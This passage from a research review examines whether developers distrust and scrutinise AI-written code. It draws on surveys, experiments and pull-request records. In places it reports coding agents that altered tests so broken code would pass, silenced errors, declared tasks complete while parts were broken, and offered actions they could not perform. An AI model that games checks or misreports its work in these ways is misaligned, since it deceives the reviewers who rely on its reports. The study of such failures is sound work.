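A 2023 security study by Perry and colleagues found a similar lack of suspicion. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), people who used an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code, yet more often thought it was safe. Assistants were far weaker then than they are now, so the result is mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI code, but the misplaced confidence may have lasted. In *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues cite later interviews in which developers felt sure they could catch an AI's security flaws, although their performance did not justify that confidence. Glas and colleagues warn that experienced developers also overtrust AI code.

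*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Only 25.0% said they read every line of AI code thoroughly before running it, and about 99% said they had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53). Self-reports cannot establish that careful reading was the cause, but these are consistent with more careful checking being helpful.

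The people in these studies, like those in Al Madi's eye-tracking study, were writing code, and they may distrust AI code only when reviewing it. A developer could accept Copilot's suggestions freely while writing and still scrutinize a colleague's AI-written pull request. The studies do rule out a simple version of the first link, in which programmers distrust AI code in every setting.

### What developers expect and what goes wrong

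Checking narrowly may do little harm if most faults are of the kind the reviewer expects. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, give the most detailed account of faults in AI-written code. They studied 230 commits in which developers said they were fixing an AI's mistake, 453 exchanges from shared ChatGPT conversations in which the user or the model pointed out an error in the code, and interviews with 20 people who regularly use AI to write code, 17 of them practitioners. Their taxonomy has 87 types of fault in eight main categories.

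Errors in what the program does, which they call functional correctness, made up 38.8% of all the cases. Build errors, such as calls to functions that do not exist, made up about a quarter. The interviews give some idea of what developers have learned to expect, and for several kinds of fault it differs from what the commits and conversations contain:

| Kind of fault | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 20) | Commits and exchanges that contained it (of 683) |
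|---|---|---|
| Build errors | 13 | 188 |
| Unsuitable algorithm | 9 | 61 |
| Incomplete features | 10 | 39 |
| Poor maintainability | 19 | About 76 |
| Configuration | 7 | 42 |
| Performance | 13 | 21 |
| Poor tests | 11 | 21 |
| Documentation | 15 | 14 |

More interviewees mentioned poor documentation than build errors, although the commits and conversations contained 13 times as many build errors as documentation problems. Some of this gap comes from the method. The interviewers asked by name about main categories such as performance, which would have prompted people to recall examples. Developers are also more likely to write "fix bug caused by Copilot" when a program breaks than when its documentation is vague.

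Individual cases show how an expectation can mislead. In one commit, the developer blamed both Copilot and their own poor review. They had thought that a function call had the wrong type, but Copilot had called the wrong function. In another, Copilot correctly updated the version number of a security library but invented the checksum, a long string that a program uses to verify a download. The program would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. A reviewer could follow the logic of that change and find nothing wrong, because the only way to catch the error is to look up the real checksum.

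The taxonomy contains only faults that somebody noticed and, in the case of commits, blamed on an AI in writing, so it leaves out the faults that slip through, which are the concern of the fourth link. Security is not among its eight main categories, which may mean that security faults are rare or that few people notice them. Deliberate testing points to the second explanation. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes the BaxBench benchmark, in which researchers attacked AI-written server programs that worked correctly and succeeded against about half of them. A reviewer who checked only the logic would have approved those programs.

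Still, AI code may not need more security checking than human code does. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared real pull requests from five coding agents with human ones, using automated searches for patterns that suggest a security weakness. Only 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained such a pattern, slightly less than the human share, and the differences between individual agents and people were small. These searches can miss weaknesses an attacker would find, but the results give reviewers no reason to worry about security only when they see an AI label.

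Other comparisons find that the mix of faults differs between people and AI. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), an automated analysis of Python code found that more than 56% of the defects in human code concerned the interfaces between parts of a program, while the AI code had very many functions that took an input they never used. Experienced reviewers, whose habits formed on colleagues' code, may therefore need to make some adjustments.

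Differences between AI and human code can also mislead reviewers about where to look, because a fault that is much more common in AI code can still be rare overall and deserve little of their time. *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work* (Knowles, 2025) reports that CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 human ones and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-assisted ones. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026), which may draw on the same data, reports that excessive reading and writing of data was about eight times as common in AI code, but that such performance problems were rare overall.

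### When narrow checking pays

In the worked example, which uses invented rates, the narrow sceptic caught 80% of logic faults and 40% of other faults, while the neutral reviewer caught 60% of both. At those rates, the sceptic catches more faults overall whenever logic faults make up more than half of the total. If they make up 80%, the sceptic catches 72% of all faults.

Logic faults, meaning those in algorithm, control flow or arithmetic, account for at most 41 of the taxonomy's 230 commits (18%) and a similar share of its conversations. With that mix, the sceptic would catch 47% of faults. If a compiler removed all the build errors before the review, logic faults would rise to about 24% of the total, and the sceptic would catch 50%. Even if every functional fault counted as logic, the sceptic would catch only 56%, still below the neutral reviewer's 60%.

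By this estimate, the low-trust reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study, who said they concentrated on logic, were looking for a minority of the faults. The more trusting reviewers, who looked for problems of readability and consistency, were also looking for a minority, since maintainability made up 11.8% of the cases in the taxonomy. According to *PROBE* (2026), coding agents that search for bugs report more local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, than human maintainers do. A sceptical reviewer who concentrates on logic may therefore duplicate the work of an AI reviewer.

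The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. A focused search might improve detection by much more than 20 percentage points, as the security instruction apparently did for Braz and colleagues' participants. Narrow checking would then be worthwhile even if the expected faults were a minority. Faults also differ in severity, so a reviewer may sensibly overlook ten clumsy variable names to find one error in a payment calculation.

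The mix of errors is changing too. The commits in the taxonomy date from January 2022 to October 2025, and many came from tools that could not run the code they wrote. Agents that compile and test a change before opening a pull request should leave far fewer build errors. More of the remaining faults will pass the agent's own tests, including cases where the agent misunderstood a requirement and so wrote the wrong tests for it. Reviewers' expectations would have to change at the same pace to stay useful.

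## What developers say about trust and checking

Surveys can reach far more working developers than experiments can, and can cover everyday work instead of a few code samples. They therefore provide most of the evidence on whether experts distrust AI code, and some on whether experts check it more closely. But what developers say about their reviewing may differ from what they do.

### How common distrust is

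In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered the question on trust, and 48.0% of them said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, 16.3% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 6.6% for many tasks including important decisions. The survey found that 12.3% did not trust it for most work.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, adds up the four trusting answers to get 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The jump may not be real, because the answer options appear to have changed. In 2025 people rated how much they trusted AI, from high trust to high distrust, while in 2026 they chose the conditions under which they would trust it. A developer who somewhat distrusts AI and checks everything it produces would have counted as distrustful in 2025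 but could count as trusting in 2026.

The earlier fall in trust is also hard to measure. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI's accuracy dropped from 40% to 29%. However, the 2025 questionnaire added a neutral option, which shifted some of the answers, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Some of the fall was probably still real, because a neutral option should draw people away from both trust and distrust, yet TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* reports that distrust rose from 31% to 46%.

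The respondents are not a random sample of developers either. Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

Many developers use AI even though they distrust its output. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers who use Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. Google's *How are developers using AI?* describes 65% of respondents as relying heavily on AI, although more than half of them chose the answer "a moderate amount".

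### How reviewers compare human and AI pull requests

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI, so that trust in AI could be compared with trust in colleagues. High or very high initial trust was reported by 52.7% for human-authored changes and 15.5% for AI-authored ones. The typical respondent rated AI changes one step lower on the scale, but 24.3% gave both the same rating and 10.9% trusted the AI changes more.

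The practitioners also said what they would usually do if part of a change was probably not wrong but they could not verify it in time:

| Usual response | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

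Of all the surveys, this one comes closest to measuring overflagging, the fifth link of the claim. The reviewer in its question already thinks the code is probably fine, so most of the changes that reviewers hold up in this situation should be sound. About 75% of respondents would hold up a human-authored change by asking for evidence, consulting someone or blocking it, and 89% would hold up an AI-authored one. The larger difference is that many who would ask for evidence about a human-authored change would refuse to approve an AI-authored one. Blocking may still be right where a mistake would have serious consequences.

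When checking difficult logic, 20.5% of developers said they would rewrite at least part of it if an AI had written it, compared with 11.1% if a person had. Rewriting AI code that was already sound is under-reliance.

Reviewers also relied on different evidence when they approved AI-authored changes. For human-authored changes, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-authored changes, only 23.8% gave that reason, while the share who relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. Relying less on tests makes sense if the agent also wrote them, but the review then depends more on the reviewer's expectations, because people can reason only through the cases they think of. A reviewer who expects an agent to get arithmetic wrong may work through a dozen calculations and never consider what happens when a user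 lacks permission.

Respondents did not report using more kinds of check on AI code. They selected an average of 3.03 methods of verifying difficult logic in human-authored changes and 2.90 in AI-authored ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. What changed was the order of their priorities. Rahman and colleagues had them rank eight activities by the time they spend on each, where 1 means the most time:

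| Activity | Average rank, human-authored | Average rank, AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Checking tests of risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
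| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |

Reviewers ranked logic the same as before and the surrounding code higher, which should help them notice duplication and poor integration. If they had narrowed their search to logic, they would probably have ranked logic higher and the surrounding code lower. On this evidence, most experienced reviewers do not resemble the narrow sceptic in the worked example.

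However, design and maintainability lost priority, even though many respondents expected problems with both. Among the 158 who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, 27.2% mentioned needless complexity, duplication or hard-to-maintain code. Checking whether the code works may leave reviewers less time to consider whether it is well designed. We can't tell from the rankings, because an activity can drop in rank while taking as many minutes as before. A reviewer who spends an hour on an agent's change and half an hour on a colleague's might spend ten minutes on design in both.

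*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, suggests that reviewers react to missing information as well as to the AI label. It also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, apparently the same respondents, so the two papers are not independent evidence. AI authorship alone did not make these reviewers reject a change. They were willing to put effort into reviewing one that was limited in scope, explained in terms of the project and checked by more than automated tests, provided that somebody would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. When they couldn't see that a person took responsibility for the change, they described delaying the review, passing it to someone else or auditing the code more strictly.

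Much of what reviewers call distrust of AI may therefore be distrust of changes that come without an explanation or an owner. This could help explain why Singh and colleagues found no effect of an AI label in their experiment. The label changed the stated source of a short revision, but participants did not have to decide who would maintain it.

### Do experienced developers distrust AI more?

The first link of the claim requires only that experts trust AI code less than human code. Surveys disagree on the separate question of whether experts distrust AI code more than beginners do.

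Stack Overflow's 2025 results suggest that experienced developers trust AI less than beginners do. TechRadar reports that 6.1% of beginners highly trusted AI, compared with 2.5% of experienced developers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted it. Among people learning to program, 37.4% trusted AI's accuracy somewhat or highly, compared with about 30% of all respondents. Yet fewer learners viewed AI tools favourably (52.8%, compared with 59.7% overall), so a favourable view of the tools does not reliably indicate trust in their output.

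A survey from Leiden University points the same way but is much weaker evidence. Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, asked 105 people how confident they were in the security of AI-generated code compared with their own. The share with no confidence at all was 5% among juniors, 14% among mid-level developers and 15% among seniors, or about two, four and five people. The researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when most respondents used ChatGPT and many used an early version of GitHub Copilot.

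Experienced respondents were more worried about how AI affected their own work. Among those with more than ten years' experience, 70% rated themselves as advanced at writing secure code without AI, but only 10% did so when using it, and half rated themselves as beginners when using it. Among students, the share rating themselves as advanced rose from none without AI to 23% with it. The most experienced group probably had only about ten members, since all its percentages are multiples of ten.

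By contrast, among the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, neither software development experience nor code review experience predicted how much less a respondent trusted AI-authored changes. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored changes had a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and disappeared in some tests.

I would be tempting to average these results, but they answer different questions.

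Stack Overflow measured trust in AI, while Rahman and colleagues measured the gap between trust in AI and trust in people. Senior developers who have seen many colleagues' mistakes may trust all code less than juniors do, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They would then report low trust in AI without showing a larger gap than juniors.

Experience is more clearly related to how carefully people say they read. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, the survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, more experienced developers reported reading AI code more carefully (a correlation of 0.27) and were less likely to accept an answer because the AI sounded confident (−0.26). The share who said they read every line thoroughly was between 9.7% and 12.9% in every group with up to seven years' experience, then jumped to 50.0% among those with 8 to 15 years. It was 53.3% among those with more.

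The two oldest groups had only 41 members between them, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The researchers did not ask how carefully people read human-written code. Veterans may read all code more carefully, in which case distrust of AI would not be the reason.

Seniority also did not guarantee that developers understood the code. The same researchers watched 14 developers build a small application with AI and then had them explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code or deliberately read it found the right file quickly, whatever their experience. Two others did so because their teams had instructed the agent to follow a structure they already knew.

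### Where the extra attention goes

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When a pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code, 57% said they paid more attention to whether the change was unnecessarily large or complex. Only 7% said they reviewed it roughly as they would any other.

Among respondents, 41% often received over-engineered solutions, 41% often found that an agent had declared a task complete while parts were missing or broken, and 39% often received output that was plausible but wrong. A reviewer can spot a bloated change within seconds from the size and complexity of the diff, but 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

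This fits the third and fourth links of the claim, because the fault that attracts extra attention differs from the one that people find hard to see. It does not show that attention to the first causes people to miss the second. Plausible faults may be hard to spot however reviewers divide their time, and 63% said they compared the agent's output with the requirements, which is a good way to find missing parts.

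Developers also disagree about where agents need watching. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and average differences between activities for 2.1%. Most of the rest could reflect measurement error and each person's own view of which tasks suit an agent. In the sessions described in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, one developer usually set up projects by hand because the AI had installed outdated or non-existent packages, while another said AI was best suited to setting up a project's structure. If both reviewed the same pull request, they would probably check different parts of it.

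Reviewers can apply such expectations to unlabelled code only if they suspect that an AI wrote it. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found that reviewers look for emojis in code comments, a wordy style and comments that explain every step. These signs are unreliable, because a conscientious beginner may also comment on every step, and anyone can delete an emoji before submitting an agent's work. One poster complained that some comments smelled like AI but added, "I just can't prove it".

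The posts also describe faults that developers had learned to expect. Agents had silenced an error message without fixing its cause, deleted methods that needed repair and altered tests so that broken code would pass. In one pull request, the AI's code skipped most user permission checks. A reviewer can search for such faults quickly, but the posts date from 2025 or earlier and describe older agents. Baltes and colleagues also found the posts by searching for "AI slop", so the conversations were likely to be hostile from the start.

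### The case for scepticism

Many practitioners would reject the idea that distrust makes a review worse. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used practitioners' arguments to build a theory of how AI affects code review. They gathered engineering blogs and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 documents, and worked out by hand how the claims were related.

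The argument for scepticism is that AI-written code can look tidy even when it contains a serious mistake. Reviewers have long treated tidiness as a sign of care, because a person who names variables well has usually thought about the logic too. Reviewers who trust tidy code relax and approve it sooner, so sceptics disregard how it looks and ask how it could fail. One practitioner compared the AI to an overconfident junior developer and wrote, "I read every line like it's a puzzle".

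On this view, sceptical reviewers take longer because they do more work, and they find more faults as a result. Agarwal and colleagues propose that thorough reviews also build reviewers' skill and their understanding of the project, while shallow reviews leave them less able to judge the next change. A team that trusted its agents too early could therefore lose the ability to tell when the agents were wrong.

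This is a good argument against careless approval, and it is consistent with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which participants repaired more errors after learning that an AI had written the code. But it treats the depth of a review as a single quantity, when a reviewer can read the logic three times and never open the neighbouring files. The theory's numbered propositions also leave out how scepticism affects the review of sound code. A reviewer who looks for ways that code could fail will sometimes imagine a failure that could not happen.

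The theory itself includes factors that could cancel the benefit. A heavy workload makes reviews shallower and reviewers less motivated, and one practitioner wrote that an engineer who has to review 200 AI pull requests in one work cycle will skim them. A sceptical reviewer also can't recover the reasons behind a piece of code if nobody had any. Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed, not validated. Its sources include vendors' marketing and complaints from enthusiastic early users, and AI may have written some of this material.

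### Distrust without closer checking

Most developers say they distrust AI-generated code, but distrust does not reliably make them check it carefully. A Sonar survey found that 96% of developers did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, according to BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code*. Sonar sells software that checks code for faults, so it benefits when developers believe that AI code needs more checking. The figure is also far above the 46% who expressed distrust in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and it probably includes many developers with only mild doubts.

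Far fewer developers report checking AI code than report distrusting it. Among less experienced developers in Sonar's survey, 66% said AI code often looked correct but was unreliable, while 40% said it took more effort to review than human code. In the Leiden survey, 61% of respondents were more cautious about putting AI code into use, but only 44% spent more time on security reviews. Fewer seniors than juniors reported the extra time (39% and 47%), though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

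In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only a quarter of respondents read every line thoroughly. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. Half of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

These figures come from different groups of people, so they do not prove that the same developers distrust code and then skim it, but some clearly do. One developer in the Bangladeshi study accepted output he doubted, planning to fix any bugs later, because he did not want to waste the money he had already spent generating it. AI providers often charge by the amount of text a model processes. Another respondent, who wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me", merged a change after a skim because the AI output included a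 confident list of problems it had supposedly handled.

Developers who check code carefully may not check the rest of an agent's work as carefully. An agent may ask permission to run commands, read files or connect to outside services, and some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, which was not a significant difference.

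Developers who knew about security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those aware of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often did this for some kind of action, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since a developer who has seen the same harmless command fifty times has little reason to review it again. Even so, the result suggests that awareness of risk doesn't make people check everything more closely.

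Distrust can also lead people to skip checking altogether. One respondent in the Leiden survey said, "I take the generated code, throw it away, and write it again myself." The respondent did this mainly to keep the code maintainable. Whenever the discarded code was sound, this was under-reliance without closer inspection.

### What self-report cannot show

These surveys cannot measure misses or false alarms, because nobody knows whether the code respondents had in mind was sound. When a developer reports blocking an agent's change, the block may have prevented a serious failure or wasted time. Developers also cannot report faults they never noticed, and those faults matter most to the fourth link, that reviewers miss errors of unexpected kinds.

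The eye-tracking studies compared reported thoroughness with recorded gaze and found that people also describe their own reviewing inaccurately. In a survey, a developer who considers careful review part of being a professional may report the review they would do if they had time. Such answers can also create misleading correlations. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, those who reported careful reading were much less likely to say they accepted code because it looked right (a correlation of −0.68). The researchers acknowledge that general conscientiousness could explain part of such relationships, since the same person supplied both answers.

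When matching questions ask first about reviewing a colleague's change and then about reviewing an AI's, respondents may feel that they are expected to answer differently. Rahman and colleagues let respondents report no difference, and about half did so on some questions. They recommend that future experiments vary the order of the two conditions or assign each to a separate group.

It is also becoming harder to know who is answering surveys. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. Five of the discarded submissions came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models, and another contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". They excluded most of the others for being incomplete, duplicate or suspiciously fast. Such strict screening can also remove some honest people.

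The most distrustful developers may be missing from the results because of who was eligible. Wu and colleagues accepted only current users of coding agents, and the Bangladeshi researchers recruited only regular users of AI coding assistants. A senior developer who tried an agent, decided its code was not worth reviewing and gave it up could not have taken part in either survey.

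## Evidence from companies and open-source projects

GitHub records who commented on each pull request, who approved it, how long it waited and whether it was merged. Researchers can use these records to study thousands of real reviews by people who were affected by the results. The records do not show whether the code was sound, so researchers cannot tell from them which acceptances missed a flaw and which objections were false alarms.

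### What the records leave out

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and review rounds | How much people wrote about a change | Silent reading, and whether the comments were right |
| Merge | Somebody accepted the change | Whether anyone read it, and which faults they missed |
| Rejection | The project did not take the change | Whether the code was sound |
| Revert (a change that undoes an earlier one) | Somebody noticed a problem and undid the change | Faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed another way |

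Rejections are hard to interpret as evidence of overflagging. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests. Apart from the clear agent failures mentioned earlier, 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicated or abandoned work, and 33.1% showed no reason.

None of these figures measures false alarms. Peralta and colleagues counted a rejection as the agent's failure if tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. If the reviewer was mistaken, they still counted the rejection as the agent's failure. If a reviewer distrusted a sound change and closed it without comment, the rejection would be in the unexplained third.

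Merge rates are similarly hard to interpret. The 2025 study *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* found that projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests meant to make programs faster, compared with 65% of people's. Distrust could explain the gap, but so could worse code or differences in who submitted it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics dominated merge outcomes for both people and agents.

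### Changes that nobody visibly reviewed

Many agent pull requests have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests. As mentioned earlier, 61.4% had no recorded review. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI tools, which leaves about 16% with a recorded human review.

People neglected human pull requests about as often as agents' pull requests. In projects that had both, people took part in reviewing 30.8% of the human pull requests and 30.1% of the agents'. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human changes. Excluding those commands and other messages to automated systems, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These counts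 still include brief remarks such as "thanks".

Reviewers may read code without leaving a comment. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of pull requests, but notes that such counts capture only written feedback. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the code before opening the pull request, which could help explain why the median agent change in *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* took under two minutes to merge, compared with more than two and a half hours for the median human change.

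Still, the records do not suggest that people generally treat AI code with suspicion. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people made with AI and found that most closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For changes made without AI, the pattern was the reverse.

Reviewers also scrutinise human code less than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI, where someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI pull requests and to 46% on the others.

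These figures count against the second link of the claim, that distrust raises effort, for the average AI-written change. They are weaker evidence about the minority of changes that people review seriously, which would include those reviewed by a sceptical expert.

### How people comment on agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers write when they do comment. It covers 278,790 conversations, each attached to a block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. In most of them, an AI tool was reviewing human code. People started 116,874 conversations about human code and only 6,519 about agents' code.

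Conversations that people started about agents' code were 11.8% longer than those about human code, which averaged 1.76 comments. The difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The extra length may not reflect closer scrutiny, because the agent wrote some of the comments. In two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent replied after the reviewer's first remarks.

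In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent promised it would, then admitted that it could not create pull requests. The reviewer wrote, "I wish you'd tell me *before* you offer". Judged by the number of rounds, this review would seem thorough, though much of it was about what the agent could do.

The kinds of comment also differed:

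| First comment by a human reviewer | On human code | On agents' code |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about context, reasons or intent | 31% | 17% |
| Suggests a change without a question or criticism | 11.7% | 32.6% |
| Functional faults, among defects raised | 43% | 54% |
| Logical faults, among defects raised | 16% | 9% |

Reviewers asked agents fewer questions and gave them more instructions. This makes sense if they believe an agent has no reasons worth asking about, as some practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey did. But a question about intent can also reveal that the author misunderstood the task, so reviewers who stop asking may miss some of these misunderstandings.

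Logical faults made up a smaller share of the defects reviewers raised in agents' code than in people's code, which does not fit the idea that sceptical reviewers look harder for logic errors there. However, the differences in defects were statistically small, and some faults that a developer would call logical may have been counted as functional. The mix of comments also depends on both which faults the code contains and which ones reviewers look for. If agents make fewer logical errors than people, reviewers could search harder for them and still report fewer.

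Zhong and colleagues also compared replacement code suggested by human and AI reviewers. Developers adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the AI suggestions. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, also on suggested revisions, an AI label had no detectable effect on acceptance. The gap on GitHub is therefore more likely due to the suggestions themselves than to the label. AI tools made more than three times as many suggestions as people did, and their adopted suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more. Developers probably ignored some sound suggestions, but the adoption rate does not show how many.

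### Duplication that reviewers may overlook

Duplicated code, which often works and looks tidy, is a possible example of a fault that gets past reviewers.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured it in 617 pull requests to one Python project, crewAI. They used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar jobs get similar lists. For each pull request, they compared every new function f with every existing function g and kept the highest similarity:

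score = max cos(v(f), v(g))

Here v is the embedding, and a cosine of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The method compares what functions do, so it can detect a rewritten copy that shares no wording with the original. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues then used a language model to classify the emotional tone of reviewers' comments in a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' changes contained less anger and disgust than comments on humans' changes, and were more often neutral or joyful. They suggest that reviewers relax when code looks plausible and passes its tests, and so don't check it for duplicates.

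Both halves of this argument are doubtful. The score is the highest value in each pull request, so a change that adds ten functions tends to score higher than one that adds a single function, even if neither copies anything. The average also doesn't show how many changes contained a real duplicate.

Tone is also a poor measure of strictness, because a reviewer can request changes politely and people may see little point in getting angry at a program. The study did not check whether reviewers had pointed out the duplicates in the pull requests with high scores, which would come much closer to measuring how often reviewers catch duplication.

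If reviewers do miss duplicates, the cause may not be distrust. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues blame too little vigilance, which is closer to over-reliance. Many of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues already expected AI code to contain duplication, so some reviewers probably think to look for it. They may miss it because finding it requires searching the rest of the project. The fourth link of the claim, that other errors slip through, could then be true of duplication even if the third, selective scrutiny, were false.

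### Twice the output and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

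As the volume grew, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and developers did not make proportionally more reverts after they adopted AI.

This is good evidence against a sudden increase in serious breakage. Nine in ten changes carried an AI label, so a sharp rise in the share of those that people had to undo would have shown up in the company's total.

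A company's revert rate is weak evidence about the quality of review, because the number of faults that get through depends on how many the code contains as well as how many reviewers catch. Suppose that 20 changes in 100 are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 8 get through. If better agents reduce the faulty changes to 10 in 100 but hurried reviewers catch only 20% of them, 8 still get through. A company that watched only its revert rate would not notice that its reviewers were catching a much smaller share of the faults.

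Reverts also cover a narrow range of faults. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than fixing it. A change that stops customers from logging in may be reverted within the hour, but a duplicated function or an unnoticed security hole may stay for years. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

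Their data also identify pull requests that revert earlier changes, but not pull requests that were later reverted. AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, probably only because people seldom use AI to undo changes.

He and colleagues looked for subtler damage by checking whether developers soon had to repair their own AI-authored changes. Within a week of merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The data did not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

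If people reviewed fewer changes and the revert rate stayed flat, some of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary for preventing reverts. But the automated reviews may have caught faults that people would otherwise have found.

The company's records show little sign of overflagging. He et al. compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge, but they went through no more rounds of review and were just as likely to be merged. This would be consistent with reviewers checking AI-labelled code slightly more closely without rejecting it more often. However, the company did not assign the label at random, so AI-labelled changes may have been harder to review.

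### Experts who discarded most of what AI wrote

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

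Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers were demanding about the code itself. Those who used Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Of all the developers, 75% said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time.

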